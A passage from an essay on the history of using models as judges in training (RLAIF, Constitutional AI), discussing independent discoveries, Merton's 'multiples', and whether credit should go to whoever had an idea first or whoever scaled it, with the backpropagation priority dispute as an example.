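The term RLCF is also too broad for tracing the history of model judges. It covers any computed reward, including a game score, so it doesn't distinguish measuring something from judging it. A reader of the article asked how RLAIF differs from a generative adversarial network. The main difference is that someone chose the standard for Anthropic's feedback model and wrote it down.

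### Independent discoveries

Several of these ideas occurred to more than one group. This happened with the two papers of 2011 and again with two in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues describe their paper as concurrent with one by Böhm and others, who also learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries and trained a summariser on it.

Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people are likely to make the same discovery. Many discoveries that seem to be the work of one person were also made by others, who published unnoticed or gave up when a rival published first. Merton pointed out that his theory was itself a multiple, since several people had proposed it before him.

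If he was right, being first is often a matter of timing, so it is less obvious what credit should reward. One answer is to credit whoever first had the idea. The best argument for this is that anyone can have an idea but working at scale takes money, so if only the large, successful version earns credit, recognition will go to the organisations with the most computers. Researchers who forget early attempts also lose useful warnings, such as AutoJudge's failure in training.

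The alternative is to credit whoever made the idea work at scale. An early failure doesn't show whether the idea was wrong or merely premature, and finding the conditions under which it works may be the harder task. Christiano and colleagues claimed credit on this basis, writing that others had already considered their basic approach and that their "key contribution" was to scale it up. Their experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time. Without that reduction in time per comparison, few people could have used the method on difficult tasks.

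A dispute over backpropagation shows how the two standards can conflict. Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a neural network should change to reduce the network's error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying algorithm in 1970, and Paul Werbos later applied it to neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized it with a paper in 1986. When Hinton received the Honda Prize in 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that the credit belonged to the earlier inventors. Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that he and his co-authors had not known the earlier history when they first published. He did claim to have shown clearly that it could learn useful internal representations. They disagreed partly because Schmidhuber was asking who came first, while Hinton was asking what had persuaded people to use the method.

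### Applying the two standards

The two standards lead to different conclusions about the music and art systems. Baluja and colleagues have a strong claim to the idea of replacing a human judge with a network. Johanson and Poli's auto rater worked better, but neither system worked well enough to give other researchers much reason to adopt the method.

The 2019 sentiment classifier is a problem for the first standard because Ziegler and colleagues used it to carry out the steps of RLAIF, but never proposed that a model's labels could be good enough for practical use. Anthropic has a better claim to having proposed this for harmlessness labels, although it was not the first to carry out the steps.

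The Cambridge dialogue system deserves credit both for being early and for working, yet none of the four papers cites it. This may be because few people outside dialogue research had the problem it solved, so few could use the result.

Merton's theory also applies to the successful version. Kwon and others published their experiments with GPT-3 as a judge only three months after *Constitutional AI*. They may have known of Anthropic's paper by then, so the timing doesn't prove that they had the idea independently. But once language models could judge text from a written description, someone else would probably have trained a model on those judgments before long.
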